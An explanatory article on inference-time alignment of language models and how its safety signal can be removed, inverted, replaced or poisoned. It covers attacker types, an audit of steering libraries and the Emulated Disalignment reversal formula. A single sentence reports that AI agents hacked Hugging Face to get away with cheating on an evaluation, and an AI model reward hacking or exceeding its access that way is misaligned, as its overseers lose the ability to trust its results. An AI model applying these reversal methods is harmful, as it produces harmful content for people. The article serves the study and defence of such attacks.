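# Reversing or replacing the safety signal in inference-time alignment of language models

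## What is inference-time alignment, and where does its safety come from?

Inference-time alignment shapes a language model's behaviour while the model generates text, without changing its weights (the billions of numbers set by training). It uses a steering signal from outside the weights, which can be a score from a reward model (a model that rates text for a quality such as harmlessness), the predictions of a second language model, or a list of numbers added to the main model's internal state. The more common approach, weight-level alignment, changes the weights through further training. Developers usually do this with supervised fine-tuning on good example answers, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model for answers that people prefer.

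The main appeal of a steering signal is that it is a separate part of the system, so a developer can adjust it without retraining anything. But someone else who gains control of the signal can also switch it off, reverse it or replace it, and the model will still produce text. How much safety remains then depends on how the model behaves without steering.

### How a model arrives at the next word

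A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with scores 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 0.73 and 0.27. The software then picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text and repeats the process.

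The model computes the scores through a long sum. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes how each token has its own vector, a list of numbers that initially encodes the token and its position. Every component of the network takes this vector as input, computes something and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into logits. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, treats it as a communication channel that all the components share. Because each component contributes by addition, researchers can add a vector from outside the network in the same way.

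Training on large amounts of text produces a base model, which continues text in likely ways. Given a harmful request, it may comply, refuse or produce unrelated text. Safety training makes refusal more likely. Many of the experiments use Meta's Llama 2 models, which come in a base version and a Chat version with safety training.

### Reward-guided decoding

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N. The language model writes N complete answers, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request three times in ten, and the reward model always scores refusals above other answers. With eight answers, the user gets a refusal with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 0.94. If the model refuses only once in a hundred tries, the user gets a refusal less than half the time, even with 64 answers. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization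 for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes this as one of the method's basic limits, because search cannot recover an answer that the model hardly ever writes.

A more general rule reweights all the possible answers. Write y for a complete answer, p_base(y) for the probability that the unsteered model gives it, and r(y) for its reward. Then the steered probability is

p(y) ∝ p_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

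where ∝ means "proportional to": one divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the probabilities add up to one. A high reward multiplies an answer's probability and a negative reward shrinks it. The number β sets the strength, in an inverse sense, since a small β means strong steering.

In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) derive the rule by maximizing the average reward minus β times the drift from the original model. They measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p(y)/p_base(y)) over the steered model's answers, which is zero when steering changes nothing. The penalty on drift matters because reward models make mistakes, and without it the best strategy would be to always give the top-scoring answer, however odd. When Lin and Zhang increased N in best-of-N on a set of exam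 questions, the reward kept rising, but accuracy first rose and then fell.

For example, suppose β = 1 and the base model can respond to a harmful request in only two ways: it refuses with probability 0.3 and complies with probability 0.7. The reward model assigns a reward of ln 3 to refusal and −ln 7 to compliance. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its reward gives 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for refusal and 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.1 for compliance. These products sum to one, so they need no normalizing, and the steered model refuses with probability 0.9.

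Steering raises the refusal probability only to 0.9 because going further would add more drift than reward. At 0.9, the average reward and the drift are both about 0.79, so the net score is about zero. A model that always refused would earn a higher reward, 1.10, but its drift would be 1.20, for a net score of −0.10. The unsteered model has no drift and an average reward of −1.03, so its net score is also −1.03. With β = 2, which doubles the weight on drift, the same rewards raise the refusal probability only to about 0.66.

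Now remove the signal. Every reward becomes zero, exp(0) is 1, and the probabilities return to 0.3 and 0.7. The additional refusals came entirely from the reward, and the base model has kept none of them. (Reversing the reward's sign, a different operation, would carry the model past its starting point towards compliance.)

Many methods apply the reward token by token instead of waiting for complete answers. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, take the most likely candidates for the next token and give each candidate v the score

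score(v) = LM(v) + w · r(text so far + v)

where LM(v) is the language model's own output for that token and w is the weight on the reward. At w = 0, ordinary decoding returns. On a set of dialogues about helpful and harmless behaviour, the method raised the average reward of a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters by 19.56% over greedy decoding. The same reward model did both the steering and the marking, so this figure mostly confirms that the mechanism works as designed. A separate comparison by GPT-4 found the steered answers better or equally good in 64.33% of cases. Too large a weight made the text less coherent, and past a certain point even the reward went down.

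*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) uses a small reward model to reduce toxic language. The reward model was trained on two million comments that people had rated for toxicity. The method multiplies each candidate token's probability by exp(βρ), where ρ is a reward between 0 and 1, so in the paper's notation a larger β means stronger steering. With a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the extra computation was only about 3%.

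Token-by-token rules approximate the formula for complete answers. An exact rule would have to average over every possible continuation of the answer for each candidate token, which is far too much to compute. Chittepu and colleagues also criticize ARGS for scoring partial answers with a reward model trained on finished ones. In their tests, ARGS did poorly on helpfulness.

### Guide models

A second language model can supply the signal too. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, use a pair of small models, one with chat and safety training and one without. For every possible next token they compute

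steered score = large base model + small trained model − small untrained model

The difference between the two small models is used to approximate the effect training would have had on the large one. *DExperts* (2021) named the two small models the *expert* and the *anti-expert*. It reduced toxic text from a version of GPT-3 with access only to that model's output.

Differences of scores become ratios of probabilities, so this is the last section's formula applied to tokens, with β = 1 and a reward of ln(p_trained/p_untrained). Suppose the small trained model begins with a refusal with probability 0.9 and the small untrained one with probability 0.3, a ratio of 3. For compliance the ratio is 0.1/0.7, or one seventh. Weighted by these ratios, a large base model that would have refused with probability 0.2 refuses with probability 0.84. In the experiments, steering a 70-billion-parameter base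 model with a pair of 7-billion-parameter models closed about 88% of the gap between the base model and its Chat version across tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety.

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) intervenes less often. The large base model writes until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold. A small aligned model then supplies a word, and the base model continues. The small model supplies only around 10% of the tokens, because base and aligned models differ mostly where the base model is uncertain.

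A guide can also do unintended damage. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, ran this procedure on pairs drawn from nine models and found that some guides made the base model perform worse than it did alone. Pairs of Qwen models failed on all six benchmarks. Results tended to be bad when the guide intervened on more than about a fifth of the tokens, but a 15% cap made difficult pairs even worse because it discarded good suggestions along with bad ones. They propose averaging the two models' probabilities, with more weight on the more confident model.

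### Steering vectors

The third kind of signal acts earlier, inside the residual stream. For the method in Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InferAligner*, the authors ran 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions through Llama 2-Chat and recorded the internal state at the last token of each prompt. They averaged each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Scaled to length one, the difference is the steering vector for that layer. They made a second vector in the same way from the target model, the one in need of protection, and used it as a detector. During generation, the state at each chosen layer changes by

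new state = old state + α · g · θ

where θ is the vector from Llama 2-Chat, α is the strength, and g is a gate that equals 1 if the detector finds harmful intent and 0 otherwise.

In a simplified example, each state has two numbers instead of thousands, the detector vector is (0.6, 0.8), and the threshold is 1.5. A request that produces the state (1, 2) gives a reading of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, so the gate opens. If θ is (0, 1) and α is 2, the state moves to (1, 4). Another request produces the state (1, 0.5) and a reading of 1.0, which is below the threshold, so its state doesn't change.

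In a safety-trained model, the state at the end of a harmful prompt is also the state that comes before a refusal. The "harmful minus harmless" vector probably carries this state over to the target model, which would explain why adding it makes that model safer. A check by Wang and colleagues fits this explanation. Adding vectors from Llama 2-Chat effectively reduced harmful answers, but adding vectors from the target model itself did not, so the safety came from Llama 2-Chat's training.

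The targets were Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned for finance, medicine and mathematics. Without steering, they answered 31.6% to 38.4% of harmful instructions. InferAligner reduced this to zero without changing their accuracy on their own subjects. It also reduced the rate for jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals, from 21.4–48.2% to at most 0.2%.

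### Why developers put safety outside the weights

The usual argument for inference-time alignment is that it avoids the computation needed for training. Fei and colleagues cite 11,776 hours of GPU time for the RLHF stage of one 405-billion-parameter model, and each new base model needs its own round of training. Khanov and colleagues note that changing the reward model means repeating the reinforcement learning, whereas a decoding method can simply use the new one. Some developers cannot train the model because its owner keeps the weights private. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3.5 to reflect recent events using only the probabilities of its five most likely tokens at each step. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes methods that vary the strength of alignment without retraining, and others that adapt each token to one user's preferences.

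A safety instruction in the prompt offers some of the same convenience. *AI Steerability 360* (2026), a software toolkit, sorts steering methods by whether they act on a model's input, structure, internal state or output; prompts act on the input. Wang and colleagues tried two safety prompts on their three models, which still answered between 7.5% and 29.2% of the harmful instructions.

Not all of these methods are for safety. Fei and colleagues use "alignment" mainly to mean following instructions, although they test safety too. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) groups together three safety methods that act on internal states, InferAligner, SafeInfer and Jailbreak Antidote. It criticizes decoding-time methods for often adding computation, reducing usefulness and transferring poorly between models. Two methods from 2026 use rewards.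 Chittepu and colleagues subtract λ times a harm score from the helpfulness reward, and choose λ on a small set of prompts so that average harm stays within a set limit. Lin and Zhang find positions where the model is uncertain, insert a token there, chosen using the reward model's gradients to raise the reward, and keep the best of several continuations.

### Safety from the signal alone, or on top of training

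Liu and colleagues steer a base model, and nearly all of its safety comes from the guide. Lin and Zhang instead steer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which already has safety training, and their signal adds a second layer of safety.

| Study | Model under the signal | Measure | Signal off | Signal on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 2 13B, base | toxic continuations | 70.4% | 0.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 2 70B, base | toxic continuations | 67.4% | 0.0% |
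| Wang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned for finance | harmful instructions answered | 38.4% | 0.0% |
| Lin and Zhang | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | harmful requests answered, under attack | 54.0% | 26.2% |
| Lin and Zhang | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | harmful requests answered, under attack | 67.8% | 59.4% |

The "signal off" column shows what an attacker gets by removing the signal and doing nothing else. The base models then behave like any system with no safety training. The finance model has no safety training either, but it answered fewer than four in ten harmful instructions, perhaps because its fine-tuning data included ordinary assistant conversations. The two Instruct models look worse, but they faced a harder test. Lin and Zhang used a prefilling attack, in which the attacker supplies the opening of the model's answer, so the 54.0% figure is a poor guide to how often Llama 3.1 complies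 with a plain request. Removing the signal from an Instruct model leaves its safety training in place, though how much that training helps depends on the attack. On the smaller model, with a weaker reward model, the signal added little even when it was on.

Chittepu and colleagues tested an intermediate case, using models that had only general instruction training on the Alpaca dataset. With the safety penalty set to zero and the helpfulness reward still active, best-of-N gave answers that a model trained to score harm rated as highly harmful. By GPT-4o-mini's ratings, however, the penalty made hardly any difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings were strongly correlated (0.73, against 0.13 for the specialised scoring models). That is plausible, but it also means that the measured size of the effect depends on which model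 does the scoring.

### How studies count a successful attack

Most experiments report an attack success rate, which Wang and colleagues define as the percentage of instructions that receive a harmful response. This definition leaves open how many tries each instruction gets and who decides whether a response is harmful.

Allowing more tries can greatly increase the measured success rate. Under a common convention, a request counts as answered if any one of K responses passes the test. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each try succeeds with probability 0.01, the probability of at least one success in ninety independent tries is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. They also sent Llama 2-Chat fifty harmful requests a hundred times each, in their original wording. Every request succeeded at least once when responses were judged by keywords,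 compared with half when a language model judged them.

The oldest kind of judge looks for stock refusal phrases and counts a response as a success if it finds none. This takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but a reply can avoid those phrases without giving any help. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Its success rate was 96.0% under keyword matching, but 2.7% when a language model judged how specific and convincing the answers were. On one of the three target models, 31 of the 50 final responses merely translated the request back into English. Which judge is stricter can also depend on the attack. A trained classifier gave the translation attack a success rate of 62.7%, compared with the language model's 2.7%, but gave 0% to an attack that wraps requests in fiction, where the language model found 37.3%.

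Human labels help show which judges are accurate. On 120 responses that Wang and colleagues labelled by hand, their model judge was right 98.2% of the time, while keyword matching and two trained classifiers reached 78.3% at best. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges on two sets of human labels. The best judge, which splits a request into sub-questions and checks the response against each one, matched the human labels in 92.3% of cases in the first set. Another, which uses a language model to give a single overall verdict, did much worse on a set of ambiguous responses. About a third of the attacks it counted as successes were failures according to the human labels, and such errors inflate the attack success rate.

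Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two rates are comparable only if they are valid estimates of comparable quantities. They liken the usual practice to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. By that standard, the fall from 38.4% to 0.0% in Wang and colleagues' finance model is good evidence about their vector, because the requests and the judge stayed the same. Comparing that 38.4% with Lin and Zhang's 54.0% would give almost no evidence about which model is safer without its safety signal.

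## Who could change the signal, and what access would they need?

A steering signal can be a small file, or even a single number in a settings file, but an attacker needs access to change it. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can change any part of the system, while a customer of a hosted service may only be able to enter text.

### Four kinds of tampering

Removal means running the model without its steering signal. Inversion means applying a safety signal with the opposite sign, which pushes the model towards the behaviour its designers wanted to prevent. Substitution means replacing the intended signal with the attacker's own. Poisoning means tampering with a signal, or with the data used to produce it, before an unsuspecting user applies it.

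The simplified steering vector from the last section illustrates all four. The internal state was (1, 2), and the signal added (0, 2) to give (1, 4). Removal leaves the state at (1, 2). Inversion subtracts (0, 2) and gives (1, 0), which is further from the intended state than the unsteered model was. If the attacker substitutes the vector (3, 0), the state becomes (4, 2). A poisoned file might hold (3, 2), which gives (4, 4). The second number then rises as the user expected, so a test of that number alone would not detect the change.

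### Four attackers

The operator of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) controls the whole system. A developer can publish a safety vector or reward model alongside the weights, but the operator can simply leave it out. The operator can also invert it or substitute another. The harm falls on people affected by what the operator does with the answers. *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (2026), which tested four families of open-weight models on tool-use tasks, concludes that any user who can download such a model can turn it into a capable harmful agent by following a known recipe.

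Operators could change the weights instead, and the choice depends partly on how much computing power they have. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, note that fine-tuning on just 100 harmful examples can almost destroy a model's safety training, but that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model takes a lot of computing power. Running two 7-billion-parameter guide models beside it adds only about 20% to the computation for each query. Steering is therefore attractive to people who have enough computing power to run a large model but not to train one, although it has less of an advantage over abliteration, which edits the weights without ordinary retraining.

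The second attacker supplies a reward model, vector or dataset that other people use. In *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (2026), Yan, Wang and colleagues describe a supplier who poses as an ordinary developer and needs only public models and consumer-grade hardware. The supplier doesn't know which model a user will run, but can package versions for several popular ones. Users judge the file by its description and by whether it does what it promises. The attack harms these users and anyone who relies on what they build. The harm doesn't have to involve refusals. For example, the vector Yan and colleagues built for their tests promotes chosen brands in shopping advice.

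Steering datasets are small, so a data supplier can have a large influence by making few changes. For example, each instruction used to compute Wang and colleagues' vector contributed a sixty-fourth of its group's average. A reward model is harder to inspect than a steering vector because it is itself a neural network, and users can't recompute it from a few dozen texts. A vector that is only a list of numbers cannot alter the main model's weights, but some file formats run code when loaded, and that code could change any file it has permission to write, including the weights.

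An intruder or dishonest employee with access to a company's servers can change any file their account can write to. If the signal is stored in a separate file with looser permissions than the weights, they could remove, invert or replace it. A check that compares the weights with a trusted copy would not detect the change, and the company's customers would receive the altered model without knowing. Someone with wider access could replace the weights too.

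An intruder could also copy the weights and run them elsewhere, without any safeguards that sit outside the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two have the same weights, but Fable 5, the version for general use, has additional safeguards around biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic judged that a highly sophisticated state attacker who made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of reaching the model's biological capabilities without those safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not believe that such attackers were prioritizing this.

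The fourth attacker is a customer of a hosted model, who has no access to the company's files. Some services return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. A customer can combine these with the predictions of guide models on their own computer, choose a token, add it to the text, and send the text back to get the next probabilities. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3.5 this way for a harmless purpose. Zhao and colleagues argue that their attack would also work on closed models that return some token scores, but they ran it only on open ones.

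Other services let customers set the steering themselves, so inverting it may be as simple as entering a negative number. Customers can change the weights only if the company sells fine-tuning. That exception matters because, in earlier work that Zhao and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on a few harmful examples removed the safety protection of ChatGPT models.

| Attacker | Possible tampering | Who is harmed | Could they change the weights instead? |
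|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of an open-weight model | removal, inversion, substitution | other people | yes, if they can afford it |
| Supplier of a shared signal or dataset | poisoning | the user, and people the user serves | only if loading the file runs code |
| Intruder or insider | all four | the company and its customers | only with access to the weight files |
| Customer of a hosted model | substitution through token probabilities; also removal and inversion if the service exposes controls | other people | only through a fine-tuning service |

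### Misuse and attacks on unsuspecting users

Operators and customers who misuse a model do so knowingly, and they can ignore a warning or a file check. To hinder them, a developer has to make the weights harder to misuse, or a hosting company has to limit the controls it offers.

The victim of a poisoned vector, by contrast, wants the intended behaviour and would willingly run a check, as would a company that suspects an intruder. A digital signature lets them verify who issued a file and whether anyone has altered it since, but it doesn't protect them from a malicious supplier, who can sign a harmful file.

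*Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) considers a more careful user, whose supplier provides the example texts, the vector, a recommended strength, and a certificate that the vector comes from those texts. The user recomputes the vector, reads the texts and tries the result on ordinary requests. All three checks can pass while the vector weakens refusals, because the supplier altered the texts before computing the vector, and the certificate proves only that the vector was correctly computed from the altered texts.

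### The audit of eight steering libraries

Yan and colleagues examined eight open-source tools for making, loading or distributing steering vectors: steering-vectors, repeng, pyreft, vLLM-Lens, EasySteer, rotalabs-steer, IBM's activation-steering and the control-vector feature of llama.cpp, a program for running models locally. None of them checks a file's digital signature or its hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone edits the file. None limits a vector's strength or monitors the model for unusual behaviour while it runs. All eight allow a vector to read and write the model's internal state at any layer, and all except llama.cpp can also access the user's files.

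Yan and colleagues count access to every layer as an excessive privilege, but a steering library needs some such access to change a model's internal state. A tighter design could confine each vector to the layer its maker chose. Installed programs normally have access to files. The missing signatures and hashes are a clearer fault, because without them users have no built-in way to notice that someone has swapped a file.

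The most serious finding is that four of the libraries can run arbitrary code when they load a vector, which could let a supplier do much more than influence the model's answers. Yan and colleagues blame pickle, a Python file format that can rebuild arbitrary objects on loading, but their table lists pickle formats for only three of the four libraries. For the fourth, EasySteer, it lists GGUF and JSON.

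The sites that host these files offer limited protection. Yan and colleagues say that scanning a file without running it is unlikely to catch code that runs when the file is loaded, and that reviewers who try a malicious vector on ordinary tasks will see it behave normally. The audit is evidence of missing protections, not of actual attacks.

### How widely people share vectors

People use vectors made by strangers. Aidakhmetov and colleagues list ready-made vectors for Llama 3, Mistral Large, Mixtral and other models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and note that llama.cpp can apply a downloaded vector with a single command-line option. For *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space* (2026), Makwana needed a working vector for comparison and found one in another group's Hugging Face collection that made a small Qwen model answer in capital letters. On Neuronpedia,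 a website for studying the inner workings of models, the page for an *Assistant Vector for Llama 3.3 70 Instruct* (2026) shows the uploader's username, a suggested strength and the vector's raw numbers.

It is harder to judge how widely vectors are shared. Yan and colleagues describe a large number of shared vectors, while Aidakhmetov and colleagues say the practice is still small compared with sharing whole models. Many of the examples concern style, such as creative writing or capital letters, so a poisoned vector may be more likely to reach users as a harmless-looking style setting than as a safety tool.

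An intruder who broke into a sharing site could have the same reach as a supplier. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 to work out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Their aim was different, but an intruder with permission to write files could alter shared vectors, and none of the eight libraries has a signature or hash check that would reveal the change.

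### Which hosted services offer steering

Neuronpedia still lets users steer models through its website. According to its *Steering* guide, users can upload their own vectors, set a positive or negative strength, and compare the default and steered answers. Programs can send up to 240 steering requests an hour. The service covers only selected models, and the guide's examples use Google's open-weight Gemma 2. An attacker could download such a model and steer it on their own computer, so the website adds convenience more than new access.

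In December 2024, Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals, launched a hosted steering service called Ember. Customers could adjust features, which are internal patterns linked to particular concepts, in models such as Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire named the retailer Rakuten and the safety group Apollo Research among its early users. According to Goodfire's *Our approach to safety*, the company removed features associated with harmful content and filtered requests and answers, but safety researchers could apply for access to the removed features. A host can therefore let customers steer a model while withholding some of its features. Goodfire deprecated the demo and the programming interface in February 2026, according to a notice on its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*.

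Anthropic once offered selected developers a trial of steering in Claude. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that they would get access to a subset of the model's internal features for research, not production. In May 2026 the software developer Sean Goedecke wrote that ordinary customers of commercial models could not access the internal states that steering requires.

### Do large providers rely on steering for safety?

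Goedecke also argued that large AI companies have little use for steering, because they can train the behaviour they want into the model. This was an outsider's guess, and a partial counterexample appeared within a month. Anthropic's Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, had a hidden safeguard that made it less effective at helping develop frontier language models. Anthropic was concerned that the model might speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards.

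Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the original description of Anthropic's safeguard, which gave prompt modification, steering vectors and a light form of fine-tuning as example methods but did not specify which ones Anthropic had used. The company expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and users would not see when it acted. Customers would have struggled to detect tampering with a hidden signal like this, since they had no way of knowing what the intended signal was doing.

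After protests from researchers, Anthropic dropped the design within days. In a statement that Willison reproduced on June 11, the company said that invisible safeguards had let it launch quickly with few false positives, but called the decision "the wrong tradeoff". In the revised system card, Anthropic confirms that the first version modified the model's capabilities at runtime, and adds that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures.

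Fable 5's replacement safeguard uses classifiers, separate models that detect requests on restricted topics. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. The programming interface blocks the request by default and returns a reason. Developers can choose what happens after a block, but this doesn't let them turn the classifier off. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company started with a very broad biology classifier so that it could release the model while refining the classifier. In September 2026, Anthropic carried the biology safeguards over to Fable 5.1.

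These classifiers are outside the weights, so an insider could remove them. A reversed classifier would block harmless requests and let harmful ones through, but the model would still respond to the harmful ones as it was trained to, including by refusing, whereas reversing a steering signal would push the model towards complying.

Steering for safety exists in research. For example, Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration, made with Anthropic, in which limits on a Llama model's internal state make its answers less harmful. But apart from Fable 5's short-lived safeguard, which may have used steering vectors, there is no public evidence that a large provider relies on steering signals for safety in production. For now, reversing or replacing such a signal would mainly affect people who run open-weight models and the services they build on them.

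## What happens when a safety reward is reversed?

Reversing a safety reward makes a model comply with harmful requests more often than removing it does. This follows from the rule for reward-guided decoding, p(y) ∝ p_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β). If an attacker changes the sign of the reward r(y), the rule favours the answers it used to suppress.

In the earlier two-answer example, with β = 1, rewards of ln 3 for refusal and −ln 7 for compliance changed the base model's probabilities from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.9 and 0.1. Reversing the signs instead multiplies the base probability of refusal by 1/3 and that of compliance by 7, which gives 0.1 and 4.9. Dividing each by their sum, 5, gives a probability of 0.02 for refusal and 0.98 for compliance.

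### Working out the reward from two models

An attacker may not have the reward model, because many developers use one in training and never publish it. A comparison of the model before and after safety training can take its place. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearranged the rule to express the reward in terms of the two models:

r(y) = β · ln(p_aligned(y) / p_base(y)) + constant

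The constant depends on the prompt but is the same for every answer. It multiplies all the products by the same factor, which cancels when they are divided by their sum, so the attacker doesn't need to know it. Rafailov and colleagues wanted a simpler way to train models on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that the formula applies to any fine-tuned model, whatever the training method, because one can always treat the model as the best solution for a reward equal to this log-ratio.

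In the example, ln(0.9/0.3) is ln 3 and ln(0.1/0.7) is −ln 7, which are the original rewards. Liu and colleagues added a log-ratio of this kind to a large base model to make it safer. An attacker subtracts it, with a strength α:

p_reversed(y) ∝ p_base(y) · exp(−α · ln(p_aligned(y)/p_base(y))) = p_base(y)^(α+1) / p_aligned(y)^α

At α = 0, this formula gives the base model. At α = 1, it squares the base model's probability and divides by the aligned model's, giving 0.09/0.9 = 0.1 for refusal and 0.49/0.1 = 4.9 for compliance, as before.

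The symmetry is clearer in odds. The base model's odds of complying are 7 to 3 and the aligned model's are 1 to 9, so safety training divided the odds by 21. Reversal multiplies the base model's odds by 21, which makes them 49 to 1. If the aligned model had refused with probability 0.99, training would have divided the odds by 231, and reversal would give odds of 539 to 1, a compliance probability of about 0.998. According to the formula, more thorough safety training gives the attacker a stronger signal to reverse.

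The log-ratio reflects everything that fine-tuning changed, including tone, format and general helpfulness, so it may not work as a safety reward in a real model. In *Emulated Disalignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this by comparing the log-ratios of safe and harmful answers to the same harmful requests. In the model families they examined, the log-ratio was consistently higher for the safe answers.

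### Reversing one token at a time

Like other token-by-token methods, practical reversal only approximates the formula for complete answers. Mitchell and colleagues apply its arithmetic to each next token and rescale the probabilities to sum to one at every step. Zhou and colleagues do the same with the sign reversed.

This shortcut can change the result. Suppose an answer starts with opening A or opening B, and both models choose each opening half the time. After A, the base model refuses with probability 0.3 and the aligned model with probability 0.9. After B, both always refuse. If α = 1 and the attacker reverses the safety signal over complete answers, compliance rises from the base model's 0.35 to about 0.82, partly because A becomes the more likely opening. Token-by-token reversal still chooses each opening half the time, because both models give the openings the same probabilities,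 so compliance reaches only 0.49.

Software that enforces a strict format by blocking forbidden tokens is short-sighted in the same way. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that a model can keep opening brackets, each of them allowed, and run out of space before closing them.

In practice, the token-by-token shortcut may do little harm. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) combined small models trained on different rewards, and compared the token-by-token version with the formula for complete answers. Over answers of 96 tokens, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two was 0.62 to 2.72, but their average rewards were nearly the same. In all six comparisons, the token-by-token version was also closer to the model that actual training produced. These rewards concerned qualities such as readability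 and vocabulary, so the result may not carry over to safety.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) measured the divergence between Llama 3.1 8B and its safety-trained version on harmful requests. The divergence was about 1.8 near the start of the answer and fell to about 0.5 later. Token-by-token reversal should therefore have most of its effect in the opening words, where refusals usually begin. The paper uses the same contrast for protection, by penalizing tokens that the base model favours more than the aligned model does.

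### Emulated Disalignment

Zhou and colleagues call their attack Emulated Disalignment because it imitates the result of training a model to be harmful, without any training. Around the same time, Zhao and colleagues also combined the predictions of several models, but they first trained a small unsafe model to act as the guide.

Zhou and colleagues tested four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each consisting of a model before safety training and a safer version of it. They used three datasets, each split into harmless and harmful requests, and two automated judges marked the answers. OpenAI's moderation tool assessed only the answer, while Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, assessed the answer together with the request. Reversal produced the highest rate of harmful answers in 43 of the 48 combinations of model family, dataset, type of request and judge.

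Full reversal was compared with three other methods that need no training. One simply gave the base model a malicious instruction, and another did the same with the safety-trained model. The third, a control, used only the base model and contrasted its predictions under a malicious instruction with its predictions under a benign one. Full reversal also gave the base model the malicious instruction, but contrasted its predictions with those of the safety-trained model. The table shows the average percentage of answers judged harmful.

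| Model family | Safety-trained model | Base model | Base model contrasted with itself | Full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 5.5 | 19.5 | 26.4 | 32.0 |
| Llama 2 | 2.1 | 21.3 | 28.0 | 37.0 |
| Mistral | 11.1 | 15.3 | 16.9 | 27.0 |
| Alpaca | 9.0 | 27.4 | 47.5 | 57.6 |

For Llama 2, reversal added 15.7 percentage points to the base model's rate, but the control added 6.7. For Alpaca, the control accounted for about two thirds of the increase. Much of the effect therefore comes from exaggerating the difference between two instructions, which can be done with any base model. The rest depends on the safety-trained model and is substantial in all four families.

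These averages look low because they include harmless requests. On the harmful requests in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, Llama Guard judged 60.2% of the reversed Llama 2 answers harmful, compared with 44.7% for the base model. On the harmless requests, the rate rose from 5.3% to 23.5%. The theory doesn't predict this, because the reward for a harmless request is mostly about helpfulness. Zhou and colleagues explain that the malicious instruction tends to produce a few hostile words early on, and the model then continues a text that is already harmful.

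An answer can count as harmful in this experiment without being useful to someone who wants to do harm. In one published example, the model answered a question about Thanksgiving turkeys with a tirade against Americans, and both judges flagged the answer. Hateful text is itself harmful, but it is weak evidence that reversal helps anyone carry out a dangerous task.

In experiments on models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, the harmful rate rose and then fell as α grew, although compliance keeps rising in the formula. The rate fell because strong reversal led to repetition and eventually to strings of meaningless characters. One likely reason is that the attacker also subtracts what fine-tuning taught the model about writing a coherent reply. Zhou and colleagues barely tuned the strength, so Llama 2 can exceed 37.0%. The same pair reached 42.2% in another of their tests, which used a different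 strength.

The attack requires the probabilities of all possible next tokens from both models, and the two models must share a vocabulary. It therefore suits people who can download and run both as open-weight models. The safety-trained model doesn't have to be built from the base model. The Llama 1 base model gave harmful answers 33.5% of the time when contrasted with Llama 2-Chat, slightly more than with its own safety-trained partner.

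### Do safer models become more harmful when reversed?

Zhou and colleagues tested this prediction with models that differed only in the strength of their safety training. They started from one base model and one set of human preferences between answers, and varied the weight on the reward relative to drift over a 64-fold range. They then reversed each model. For comparison, they trained another series of models directly towards the answers people had rejected. A reward model trained on the same preferences scored all the answers for safety.

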